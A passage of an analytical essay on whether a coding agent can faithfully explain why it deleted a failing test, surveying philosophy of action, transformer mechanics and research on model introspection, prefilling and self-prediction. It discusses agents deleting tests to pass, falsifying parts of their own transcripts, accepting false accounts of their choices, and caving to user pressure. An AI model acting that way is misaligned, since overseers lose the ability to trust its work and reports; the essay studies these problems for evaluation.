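Used this way, the account can help even if the agent doesn't remember the deletion and has no insight into its cause, because she can check whatever the account points to. But an agent that favours B may pick out only the lines that fit B, so she should also look for lines that don't.

The shared-record problem also goes away if the agent has evidence she lacks. She may have only a summary of its chain of thought, while the full text is still in its context window. Its parameters, which produced the deletion, may also carry information about how it reacts to comments like this one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence for this kind of advantage. It found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

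### Ten answers from the same agent

A model's answers vary, so an evaluator might ask it the same question ten times. Suppose all ten answers are yes to explanation A. If she treats the answers as independent, she multiplies the odds by 1.125 for each one, and the probability of A rises to about 0.76. With the open question, she would multiply the odds by 5 for each answer and reach nearly ten million to one.

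One agent's view of one deletion doesn't justify nearly that much confidence. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the answers are independent given whether A is true, and these ten share the same parameters, transcript and question. Suppose the agent accepts eight in ten false explanations, but always gives the same answer about a given explanation. After the first yes, the other nine are certain, so ten yeses have the same ratio as one and the probability of A stays at 0.53. Real models are less consistent than this, so asking again may help a little.

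Starting a new session each time doesn't make a model's answers independent. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, no session could pass anything on to another, yet DeepSeek V4 opened its explanation by thanking the user in 108 of its 114 sessions. In 68, it used a word such as "stereotype", apparently to criticise its own reasoning. It was the most self-critical of the six models and also the most biased. Its self-criticism may well have been correct, but a model that admitted to stereotyping out of habit would have done so just as often, so the count is weak evidence that the criticism is true.

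The evaluator learns from the ten answers how consistently the agent gives this answer to this transcript. She still doesn't know whether it would have given a different one if B had been true. To find out, she has to change something the ten answers share or gather evidence without asking the agent.

### Having a reason and acting for it

The agent may have been trying to get a passing score and also have believed, after reading the comment, that the test was obsolete. In that case, the evaluators disagree only about which reason it acted on.

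The American philosopher Donald Davidson made this distinction central to his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", later included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his view, someone who acts for a reason favours actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. But she can have such a reason, act in line with it, and still have acted for a different reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of someone who has a favourite show she could watch, but turns on the television because she is lonely and wants company. Davidson argues that loneliness is her reason only if it caused her to turn the television on.

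Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons could be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again. The view still has critics. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson can explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another only by adding that some reasons are motivationally stronger, and that his opponents can say this too. The evaluator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because both sides accept that an agent can have two reasons and act on one. She also doesn't need to assume that a coding agent has beliefs and attitudes in Davidson's sense. She can treat a reason as any consideration in the transcript that could have led to the deletion.

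Agreement that the agent had a certain reason is therefore weak evidence that it acted on that reason. The agent's chain of thought mentions both the failing test and the comment, so any careful reader would list both considerations. If the agent lists them too, the evaluator has no better idea which one led to the deletion.

Davidson thought that people usually know their own reasons, and know them without evidence. But he saw a particular risk of error when someone has two reasons and likes only one. In his example, you poison Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive made you do it. The deleted test is a milder case of this, because B is more flattering than A. Davidson also observed that what people later call the reason was often just one consideration among many at the time. An agent that explains the deletion in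 a single sentence may be simplifying in the same way.

Testing the agent with the comment removed would help, but it would mainly show what the agent tends to do. Davidson points out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows break which windows. Similarly, the comment could have caused this deletion even if such comments rarely cause deletions.

### Whether the agent has to recognise the explanation

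So far the agent's account has mattered only as evidence about a cause. Alfred Schutz, a Viennese philosopher of social science, gave people a larger say in how others explain them. His *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences* (1954) replies to Ernest Nagel, who thought that social scientists should use the methods of natural science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz*, the reply was that people, unlike electrons, interpret their world. They understand themselves and one another as going to school, making a purchase or getting married, and social scientists have to build their concepts on the ones people already use.

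This is the idea behind Schutz's postulate of adequacy, which Eberle (2014) quotes in full in *Methodological Implications of Phenomenological Life-World Analysis*. The postulate requires that if someone acted as a scientific model of human action describes, the act would be understandable in everyday terms, both to that person and to the people around them.

The postulate is a strong reason to consult the agent because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory of what caused the act. What someone is doing often depends on a larger plan, which at first only that person fully knows. Suppose the coding agent had removed the old test as the first step in writing a better one, and then ran out of time. "It deleted the test to get a passing score" would misdescribe the act, and an evaluator who saw only the deletion would need the agent to tell her so. But Schutz was thinking of people with conscious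 experience, and a coding agent may have had no plan beyond what it wrote down. Eberle proposes a stricter version of the postulate, in which the actor's own perspective is the final reference point, although no outsider can fully understand it.

But the postulate requires only that the act be understandable, so a false explanation can satisfy it. Anyone can understand deleting a test either to get a passing score or because the test is out of date. Eberle has a similar worry about economics, where models with quite unrealistic assumptions can satisfy the postulate if an ordinary person could make sense of the behaviour in them.

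The sociologist Max Weber, whose work Schutz built on, had asked for more. He held that even an interpretation that makes perfect sense is only a hypothesis until experience shows that events probably do follow one another in that way. He took this causal requirement from Johannes von Kries, who imagined a coachman falling asleep and driving off the road, where lightning kills his passenger. The passenger might have lived if the coachman had stayed awake, but sleeping coachmen don't in general make death by lightning more likely. To apply Weber's requirement to the deleted test, the evaluator would check other runs to see whether agents delete tests more often when a passing score depends on it. Schutz came to treat the causal requirement as a special case of making sense, and Eberle notes that Schutz's final wording no longer requires a model to fit experience.

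Schutz recognised that people have no special insight into everything that motivates them. He distinguished in-order-to motives, the goals people have in mind, from because motives, the past influences that led them to adopt those goals. People can discover their because motives only by looking back on what they did, as observers of themselves. A passing score would be the agent's goal, and if the evaluator is wrong about it, Schutz gives her a good reason to let the agent correct her. But if she wants to know whether the programmer's wording led the agent to adopt that goal, the agent has to work out the answer from the past, as she does.

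## What a model can recover by rereading its own transcript

When a coding agent explains why it deleted a test, both the agent and the evaluator can reread the transcript. The agent may also have information the evaluator lacks, because a language model that processes its own text again can recreate much of the internal activity that produced it. How much it recreates depends on how the evaluator asks the question and on any changes made to the transcript since it was written.

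### How a question reaches the earlier text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's list. The values computed along the way are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process for the next token.

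The activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing that comes later can change them. When the evaluator asks "Why did you delete the test?", her question doesn't change the activations at the delete command. The software usually keeps the part of those activations that attention uses, and it can recompute any it has discarded by running the same tokens through the same parameters. Shkolnikov (2026) writes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the tokens processed so far determine the state of a model whose parameters are fixed.

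While the model reads the question and writes its answer, attention can draw on those earlier activations, including the ones at the old comment and the ones just before the delete command, where the model had computed that a deletion was a likely continuation. A model with the same parameters and the same tokens gets back the activations as well as the words, unlike a person rereading an old email, who doesn't get back the state of mind in which they wrote it.

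This access is limited because each layer can read only what earlier tokens passed on to that same layer. If a model has 48 layers and works something out in layer 40 as it writes the delete command, only layers 41 to 48 can read it later, which leaves few layers to turn it into an answer. So the model can pick up parts of the earlier computation but can't simply replay and describe it, and only experiments can show which parts it uses.

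### Four ways to ask

The evaluator can ask the agent her question in at least four ways, and these give it different access to the deletion.

| What the evaluator does | Text before the question | Parameters | Activations at the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the same conversation | Identical, if the software has removed nothing | Same | The original ones |
| Re-enters the exact transcript | Identical, if she restores everything | Same | Almost identical copies |
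| Quotes the transcript in a new conversation | The same words in a new setting | Same | New ones, from reading a quotation |
| Asks a newer version of the model | Identical at best | Different | New ones, from a different model |

Re-entering the transcript exactly requires restoring the opening instructions, the tool descriptions, the chain of thought and the markers that separate speakers. Even then, small differences remain. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) explains that modern models calculate with limited precision, so a result can depend on which other requests the computer is handling at the same time. These differences matter most where two options were almost tied.

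When she pastes the transcript into a new chat, different tokens come before it and the markers label it as part of her message. The new activations may resemble the original ones, since the same parameters are processing the same words. But the model made the deletion in the middle of a task, with a user waiting for passing tests, and in the new chat it is commenting on a log. Rereading the transcript may therefore not recreate the state that led to the deletion.

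A newer version of the model has different parameters, so the exact same transcript produces different activations. Geiping trained several models further and tracked facts about their internal activity. In most of the categories tracked, many of those facts had changed by the end. If a newer version tells the evaluator "I deleted the test because it was obsolete", it is explaining what another model did. The explanation may well be right, particularly if the two versions behave similarly, but the newer version has no access to the original computation. The evaluator should therefore record the exact version that ran the task and question that version while the developer still offers it.

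### When part of the transcript is gone

Even if the evaluator continues the same conversation, the software may have changed the text since the deletion. Some systems remove the chain of thought from earlier turns before they pass the model a new question. The agent then loses both its written reasoning and the activations that depended on it. Just before it wrote the delete command, it had written several lines about the failing test and the old comment. Without those lines, the software has to compute new activations for the command, as if the model had deleted the test without writing down any reasons. If the evaluator has kept the full transcript, she has more information about the episode than the agent does.

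Long tasks cause a different loss, because the software may replace the older part of the conversation with a summary when the context window fills up. The model often writes this summary itself. Suppose it writes one that includes the words "removed obsolete discount test". Later, the evaluator asks why it deleted the test, and the model replies that the test was obsolete. It may only be repeating the summary, in which case she has one self-report and not two. The summary may deserve more weight than the reply, because the model wrote it with the original text still in its context window.

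### When the difference was a random draw

Some questions about an act have no answer anywhere in the model. Suppose that after the second failed repair, the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a next word that leads to deleting the test and 0.4 to one that leads to a third repair. Software outside the network then picks one of the two at random. The evaluator can reasonably ask why deletion had become so likely, since something in the agent's activations made it so. But the model contains nothing that explains why the agent deleted the test in this run and tried a third repair in another run that was identical up to that point, because the agent was in the same state both times and only the random draw differed.

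Random sampling can produce an answer that the model rated below the alternative. Shkolnikov showed two models a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than four entries in which something went offline. The experiment measured which answer each model favoured before the software drew one. The sampling rule usually excluded the false answer, but left it possible in 123 of 480 cases for one model and 31 of 480 for the other. In those cases, about one response in five was false, and some of the false responses came from models that had favoured the true answer. Asking such a model why it had lied would assume a motive that played no part in the response.

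The agent may still reason from whatever the draw produced. If the draw puts "obsolete" into its chain of thought where "failing" was almost as likely, the next few sentences will build on "obsolete" and may lead to the deletion. Both the agent and the evaluator can then find the reason for the deletion in the transcript.

### The argument that a chatbot cannot know

Many people have argued that a chatbot can't know why it wrote something. The model keeps nothing between messages, so the chat program sends it the whole conversation again each time. Since only the text survives, they argue, the model's thought process is lost immediately. They say that when someone asks for an explanation, the model writes what a person might have said, because it learned from text in which people justify themselves, so any match with the real cause is a coincidence.

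Even if only the text survives, a model with the same parameters can recompute its earlier activations from it. The argument's comparison of the text to a diary that someone else might have written leaves this out.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a more careful version of the argument. Like Eftekharizadeh, he starts from the fact that a model writes its explanation in a separate run. He proposes calling such explanations "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they are supposed to describe. An explanation can reflect information about how the model produced its answer only if that information is accessible when the model writes the explanation.

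That conditional is correct, but its first half is false for an ordinary transformer that still has its full context. The run that writes the explanation can read activations from the run that wrote the answer. Sarkar also cites studies in which models explained their own answers wrongly. These studies are good evidence that models often fail to use the information available to them, but that is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

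Sarkar requires a true explanation of a model's output to refer to something like the model's training data, parameters or activations, and accepts that people's explanations of themselves almost never meet a comparable standard. But explanations A and B don't describe mechanisms. The agent's answer could therefore help the evaluator choose between them without describing a mechanism, as long as the answer depended on what caused the deletion.

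The argument is most convincing about training. People who rate a model's explanations can't see its activations, so they usually have to reward an explanation for sounding right rather than for describing the model accurately. Geiping similarly notes that models don't observe their own internal states during training and can learn only indirect associations with them. A model could therefore have access to the relevant activations without having learned to use them.

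A model can work out the right cause of its behaviour from good evidence in its transcript, so a correct explanation need not be a coincidence. For example, if an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it would delete a test because a comment made it obsolete, it can reread that line and repeat the reason. The explanation would be as reliable as the line itself.

Geiping tested whether training could give models the missing skill. Many current models divide some of their layers into small sub-networks called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert in layer 17 was ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. The text doesn't show the answer, but anyone who can inspect the network can check it. One of the models has 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess would almost always be wrong.

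The models learned to answer most types of question. These included some about the words they had written in their previous turn, though accuracy on those questions varied greatly between model families. They couldn't learn to say what share of the weight the leading expert had received. Training also changed the models' internal activity, which sometimes changed the correct answer. In those cases the models mostly gave the new answer, which suggests they were tracking their current state and hadn't just memorised which expert usually handles which word. When two experts were almost tied and rounding decided between them, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which was correct.

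So a transformer can learn to report on its earlier activity. The ordinary models that evaluators question haven't had this training, and Geiping's models rarely answered correctly in conversation before the training. Reporting which expert handled a word is also far simpler than explaining why an agent deleted a test. The models could identify the expert for words in the user's messages too, so they can't use this ability to tell whether they wrote a text.

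### Reporting a secret choice

Better access to earlier activations wouldn't help a model report a decision it never made. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The experimenter's software wrote the reply DONE, so the transcript, and therefore each model's state, was the same in every run. A model couldn't have secretly chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another.

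When a later message asked which option they had chosen, the models answered anyway, and their answers across runs were spread over the ten options. Someone who saw only one run would have thought the model was revealing a secret choice it had made earlier.

In a second condition, the opening instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9%. When the question asked for the two-digit number listed beside the option, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. In a third condition, the software let a model pick an option at random and added that pick to the conversation. The model's later answers matched the pick in about 99% of cases.

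The models' explanations followed the same pattern. Once a randomly picked option was in the conversation, the models gave reasons for it, whichever option it was. When the instructions supplied a choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, the models gave that reason.

Shkolnikov uses these results to reinterpret an earlier study in which Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret concept at several points in a guessing game. The answers changed over time, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' beliefs were drifting. In the new experiment, answers drifted similarly when no choice existed, but almost never when the instructions had supplied one. The models in the earlier study may therefore have had no settled belief to drift.

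The argument about identical transcripts is very strong because it follows from how these models work, not just from how two of them behaved. It rules out a choice that differs between runs, but not a preference that all the runs share, such as a general lean towards option 8. In the contrasting condition, the choice was written in the conversation and the models only had to read it, so this condition doesn't show that they could recover a decision they had made but not written down. A model with a chain of thought might have written "I'll take 8" before it replied, in which case the choice would have existed.

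For the deleted test, this means the evaluator should be wary of the agent's claims about when it decided. An agent that had decided nothing when it read the comment could still write later, "I had made up my mind as soon as I read the comment." She can check this claim by restarting the agent twenty times from just after the comment. If it deletes the test in nine of the runs, the decision had not yet been made at that point.

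### Words put into the model's mouth

An evaluator who asks a model "Why did you do this?" assumes that the model did it. But software can insert text into the model's side of a conversation, which developers call prefilling. Researchers can use this to test whether a model can tell its own words from someone else's, and whether it does so only by rereading the transcript.

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) summarises introspection experiments that Lindsey (2026) describes in full in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and would have been different had the model's internal state been different. The internal state must also influence the report without going through text the model has already written, which excludes a model that merely rereads its own words and draws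 a conclusion. The model must also have registered the fact about itself internally before reporting it, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence of this.

The experiments use concept injection, in which researchers record the activations that go with a word such as "bread" and add them to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. In one experiment, they told models that someone might inject a thought and asked whether the models noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The same injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't simply agreeing. Lindsey warns that even in the successful trials, the model may have made up its description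 of how the thought felt.

The experiment with prefilled words is closer to the evaluator's situation. Researchers showed the model a sentence, for example about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked which word came to mind. They then prefilled "bread" as its answer. When they asked whether it had said that on purpose or by accident, the model usually apologised and called it an accident.

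The model could have concluded that "bread" was unintended just by rereading the transcript, since the word has nothing to do with paintings. To find out whether it did, the researchers injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations at the original sentence, before the forced answer. The text stayed the same, but the model now tended to accept the word as intended. In one case it said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting.

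Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Injecting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, nor did injecting the right word after the forced answer instead of before it. The model's judgement of its own words therefore depended partly on its activations before the answer. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

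It is less clear what information the model used. Anthropic tentatively suggests that it compared the word with a stored prediction of what it was about to output. Or it may have computed afresh what it would have output, using earlier activations that now contained "bread". Lindsey describes these as two ends of a range and doesn't claim to know where the models fall on it. Either way, the result contradicts the view that a model can use only its words.

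The model used real information about its earlier state to decide whether it had meant to say "bread", but then invented a reason for having said it. An agent could likewise correctly report that it meant to delete the test but give the wrong reason, so the fact that it recognises an act as its own isn't evidence that its explanation is faithful.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the work on injected thoughts in open models. They also examined a simpler explanation, that an injection makes the model assign low probability to ordinary text, and the model then reports that something is off. The paper also notes that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, so models without this training may be capable of more than they show.

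If a model denies writing words mainly because they look improbable, it should be good at spotting an out-of-place word such as "bread" and much worse at spotting a plausible insertion. Coding agents often delete files, so if someone inserted a delete command into a transcript, the agent might find it ordinary and explain why it had written it.

### Telling a model that it chose the other option

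A person can also give a model a false account of what it did without changing the transcript. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this on people and on models. For people, Wu adapted the experiment with switched photographs. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI-written responses and chose the better one. In four of each participant's twenty trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected and asked why they had selected it. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials. But in about a third of the trials, their reasons fitted the response they had actually chosen. Some people may have kept a trace of their choice even though they accepted a false record of it.

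Wu then tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. The next message said the model had chosen the other one, with wording such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to say more. The model's actual choice and reasons were still in the conversation, so it could have checked. In a control condition, the message named the response the model had actually chosen.

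Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In one pilot-study example, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A unhelpful and repetitive and chose Response B. When thanked in the next message for preferring A, it replied that A was stronger because A was direct and focused, and that B was confusing.

Models also accepted the false attribution more often when their original preference was weak, but the measure of weakness is rough. Wu counted a preference as weak if human raters had favoured the other response, and a model can strongly prefer a response that human raters did not.

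To find out how the models noticed the error, Wu ran the test again but had them give only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still noticed the error almost every time. The surge "from near-zero to over 50%" in the paper's abstract refers only to DeepSeek-R1.

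Wu concludes that some models had only been matching the new message against their earlier text. This is plausible, but the models could have passed both versions by matching text, because the letter they had answered with, such as "B", was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 went along with the user in half the trials even though it could have reread its answer, so its failures don't show that it had lost access to its choice. The models that noticed almost every time may simply have read the letter, so their success doesn't show that they remembered choosing it.

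In the third condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Wu left out two models because a coding error had combined this pressure with a false attribution. Models that had reliably corrected a false statement about their choice thus abandoned that choice when a user disagreed with it.

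This shows how easily models change their minds, but a model can give in without misreporting the past. It can accept that it chose B and now prefer A. On these pairs, that may often be reasonable, since researchers and raters agreed on only 63% of comparisons in the dataset. Under similar pressure, an agent might say that deleting the test was wrong without changing its account of why it did so. The evaluator has to read the reply closely to tell whether the agent has changed only its judgment of the deletion or also its account of the reasons.

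The fifteen models didn't include the largest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and newer models may do better. Their task was also unusually easy to check, because a single letter in the record was enough to determine the answer. A transcript usually has no line that establishes a motive. An agent could reject "You deleted two tests" by counting the deletions, but may find nothing in the text that contradicts "You deleted a test to get a passing score."

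### Whether the record is genuine

The evaluator also can't simply ask the agent whether a transcript is its own, because the answer may depend on how the question is worded. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests several wordings. One asks models whether they generated the earlier messages or someone inserted them, another doesn't mention insertion, and a third mentions a possible attack and has the model reason before answering. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out that models tend to say yes when asked whether they have detected tampering, so it changes a model's answer without telling it and observes whether the model reacts unprompted. It also reviews earlier work in which researchers altered a chain of thought and then asked about it, and reports only modest rates of detection.

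A model can also reach a correct verdict without any special access. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that trained chat models recognise and react to their own output. In its detection test, the instructions tell the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its response, and suggest looking for an abrupt change of style or a first sentence it wouldn't naturally have used. A careful human reader could also notice a change of style. To show that the model relied on something other than the text, an experiment has to alter the model's activations and leave the text unchanged, as the "bread" experiment did.

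The agent may have made its transcript unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on an incident at OpenAI, found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If the evaluator and the agent both work from a false transcript, they can agree and both be wrong. The evaluator should check the transcript against evidence the agent couldn't alter, such as file snapshots or logs on a separate machine, before asking the agent to explain anything in it.

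## Whether a model knows more about its behaviour than another reader

An agent that can recover some of its earlier computation may still explain its behaviour no better than anyone else would. Researchers can measure whether it does better. They ask the model to predict what it will do, ask another reader with the same information to make the same predictions, and then check both against what the model does:

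advantage = accuracy of the model's predictions about itself − accuracy of the other reader's predictions about the model

On this measure, a model has privileged access if the advantage is above zero. Nisbett and Wilson used much the same standard for people when they compared subjects' reports with outsiders' guesses.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the coding agent predicts whether it would delete a test in 100 new situations and gets 80 right. To measure the shared-record problem, the evaluator gives the same material to a different model, which gets 79 right. The agent's advantage is one percentage point, so nearly all of its success came from things another reader could also work out.

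The other reader must have the same information as the model. If the evaluator had withheld the agent's chain of thought and the second model had got only 65 right, the 15-point gap might have come entirely from the missing text.

*In Context*-style tests of a model's settings show how easily accuracy can mislead.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an example involving temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Later tests showed that its answer followed the style of the sentence, not the actual setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could also infer the temperature, and the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate.

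Even a real advantage over another reader can have more than one source. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds a second condition for introspection, that the report must come from monitoring the process that produced the behaviour. A report based only on a fact the model stored about itself during training fails this condition. If the coding agent has learned that it tends to cheat, knowing this may help it predict its behaviour, but does little to explain why it deleted this particular test.

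### Predicting one's own answers

Later studies build on a comparison that Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made in *Looking Inward*. They gave each model a prompt, such as a number sequence to continue, and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether the next number would be even. Asking about a property stopped the model from passing by simply answering the prompt. The model also had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

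Before training, the models' predictions of their own behaviour were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained the models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. To compare self-prediction with prediction by another model, they trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall.

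In another experiment, researchers took a model that could predict its own behaviour and trained it to behave differently, without giving it any examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Its predictions changed to match the new behaviour. If it had only memorised facts about its old behaviour, it would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its own answer by internally computing the answer and then identifying the property. That could work when the answer is a single number, but their models struggled when it was long, such as a story. A coding agent may likewise struggle to predict a deletion that comes after hundreds of commands.

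Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that a model may predict its own behaviour better than a different model does simply because it is more similar to itself. They therefore tested 21 open models, including some that differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

In the first of two experiments, Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it questions such as which was better English. The models usually favoured the grammatical sentence by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly after correction for chance. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched a nearly identical model's.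 Song and colleagues found no such effect after controlling for similarity between models, either here or in a second experiment on predicting words.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little before training. The objection about similarity weakens the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but it is less of a problem for the experiment with changed behaviour, where the predictions matched the new version of a model rather than the closely related old version. Lindsey concludes from both studies that models predict themselves better than other models can because the predictor and the predicted model have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing.

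Training doesn't always give a model an advantage over another reader either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how they would respond to altered prompts. Each model also trained on claims about the other. Their predictions became much more accurate, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The paper also reports mixed results for prompts with a planted hint, the case closest to asking whether the old comment triggered the deletion. Binder and colleagues found no advantage there, while a 2026 study by Li and colleagues did.

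### What models say about themselves and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test, mostly on models without special training. It covers nine evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when a user objects
- picking answers that score well but that the model believes are wrong
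- misusing tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy as a customer service agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail and similar acts in simulated workplaces

The twelve entries are six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

In the evaluation about objecting users, for example, the researchers measured how often each model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject, and the model had to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions don't track the differences between subjects. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject also scores 0.

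| Who answers, and about whom | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
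| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test items | 0.35 |

More information improved predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. When the exact items were provided, answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour at least as well as answers about the model itself. The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, also used a model's history better than the model did. Some of the models were small, so part of that gap may reflect the analyst's skill. But models also predicted their own behaviour from their own history no better than they predicted another model's behaviour from that model's history.

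The figure of 0.35 slightly exaggerates how well other models do, because averaging several answers cancels some of their random errors. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of only 0.02.

A result like this means little if the models all behave alike, because a model then has nothing distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to individual models, compared with up to about 97% on the airline tasks. The airline tasks should therefore be the best place to find self-knowledge. But the models saw only the opening of each task and had to forecast a long conversation from it, so a poor forecast doesn't show that they lacked self-knowledge. Some of the newest models also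 never misbehaved in certain evaluations, which left no differences to predict.

The models consistently predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the gap was 15 percentage points when models were given only a description and 9 points when they were given the exact items. On the test of tool misuse, their predictions averaged 42 points below their measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with agents in general after seeing the test results, so it is more tentative than their planned analyses.

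This bias makes the low correlations harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. A constant prediction like this scores 0, whether the model doesn't know its behaviour or won't admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried to separate these two explanations but acknowledge that they couldn't do so fully. In either case, a model's claim that it would never delete a test is poor evidence for an evaluator.

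Most of this evidence concerns rates across many situations, whereas the coding agent has to explain one deletion it has already made. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the two might differ because a model's activations contain information about its answer to a single prompt while it is giving that answer. No single run contains the rate at which the model would delete tests across hundreds of tasks. Their results are therefore a strong reason to distrust a model's answer to "Do you delete tests when you cannot fix the program?" but a much weaker reason to distrust its answer to "Why did you delete this test?"

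### Whether explanations help others predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes closer to that second question because it tests explanations of particular answers. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, must then say how the first model would judge a similar patient who differs in at most two features. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If the explanation identifies what influenced the answer, the prediction made with it should be more accurate.

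The study expresses the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the average gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

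The advantage is consistent but small. In every family, borrowed explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the remainder may come from the chain of thought, which a model can use when it explains itself but the outside explainer didn't have. The Gemma 3 models don't write one, and their advantage was the smallest, though still clearly above zero. If an evaluator has the agent's full chain of thought, the agent's advantage is probably closer to the Gemma result.

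In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned facts about themselves in training rather than introspecting. This could happen, for instance, because knowing their own abilities helps models plan long tasks.

Despite the average, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The stated principle, which had made the first choice sound reasonable, implied that GPT-5.2 would again let the car continue, but it swerved into the men.

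### How far the two studies disagree

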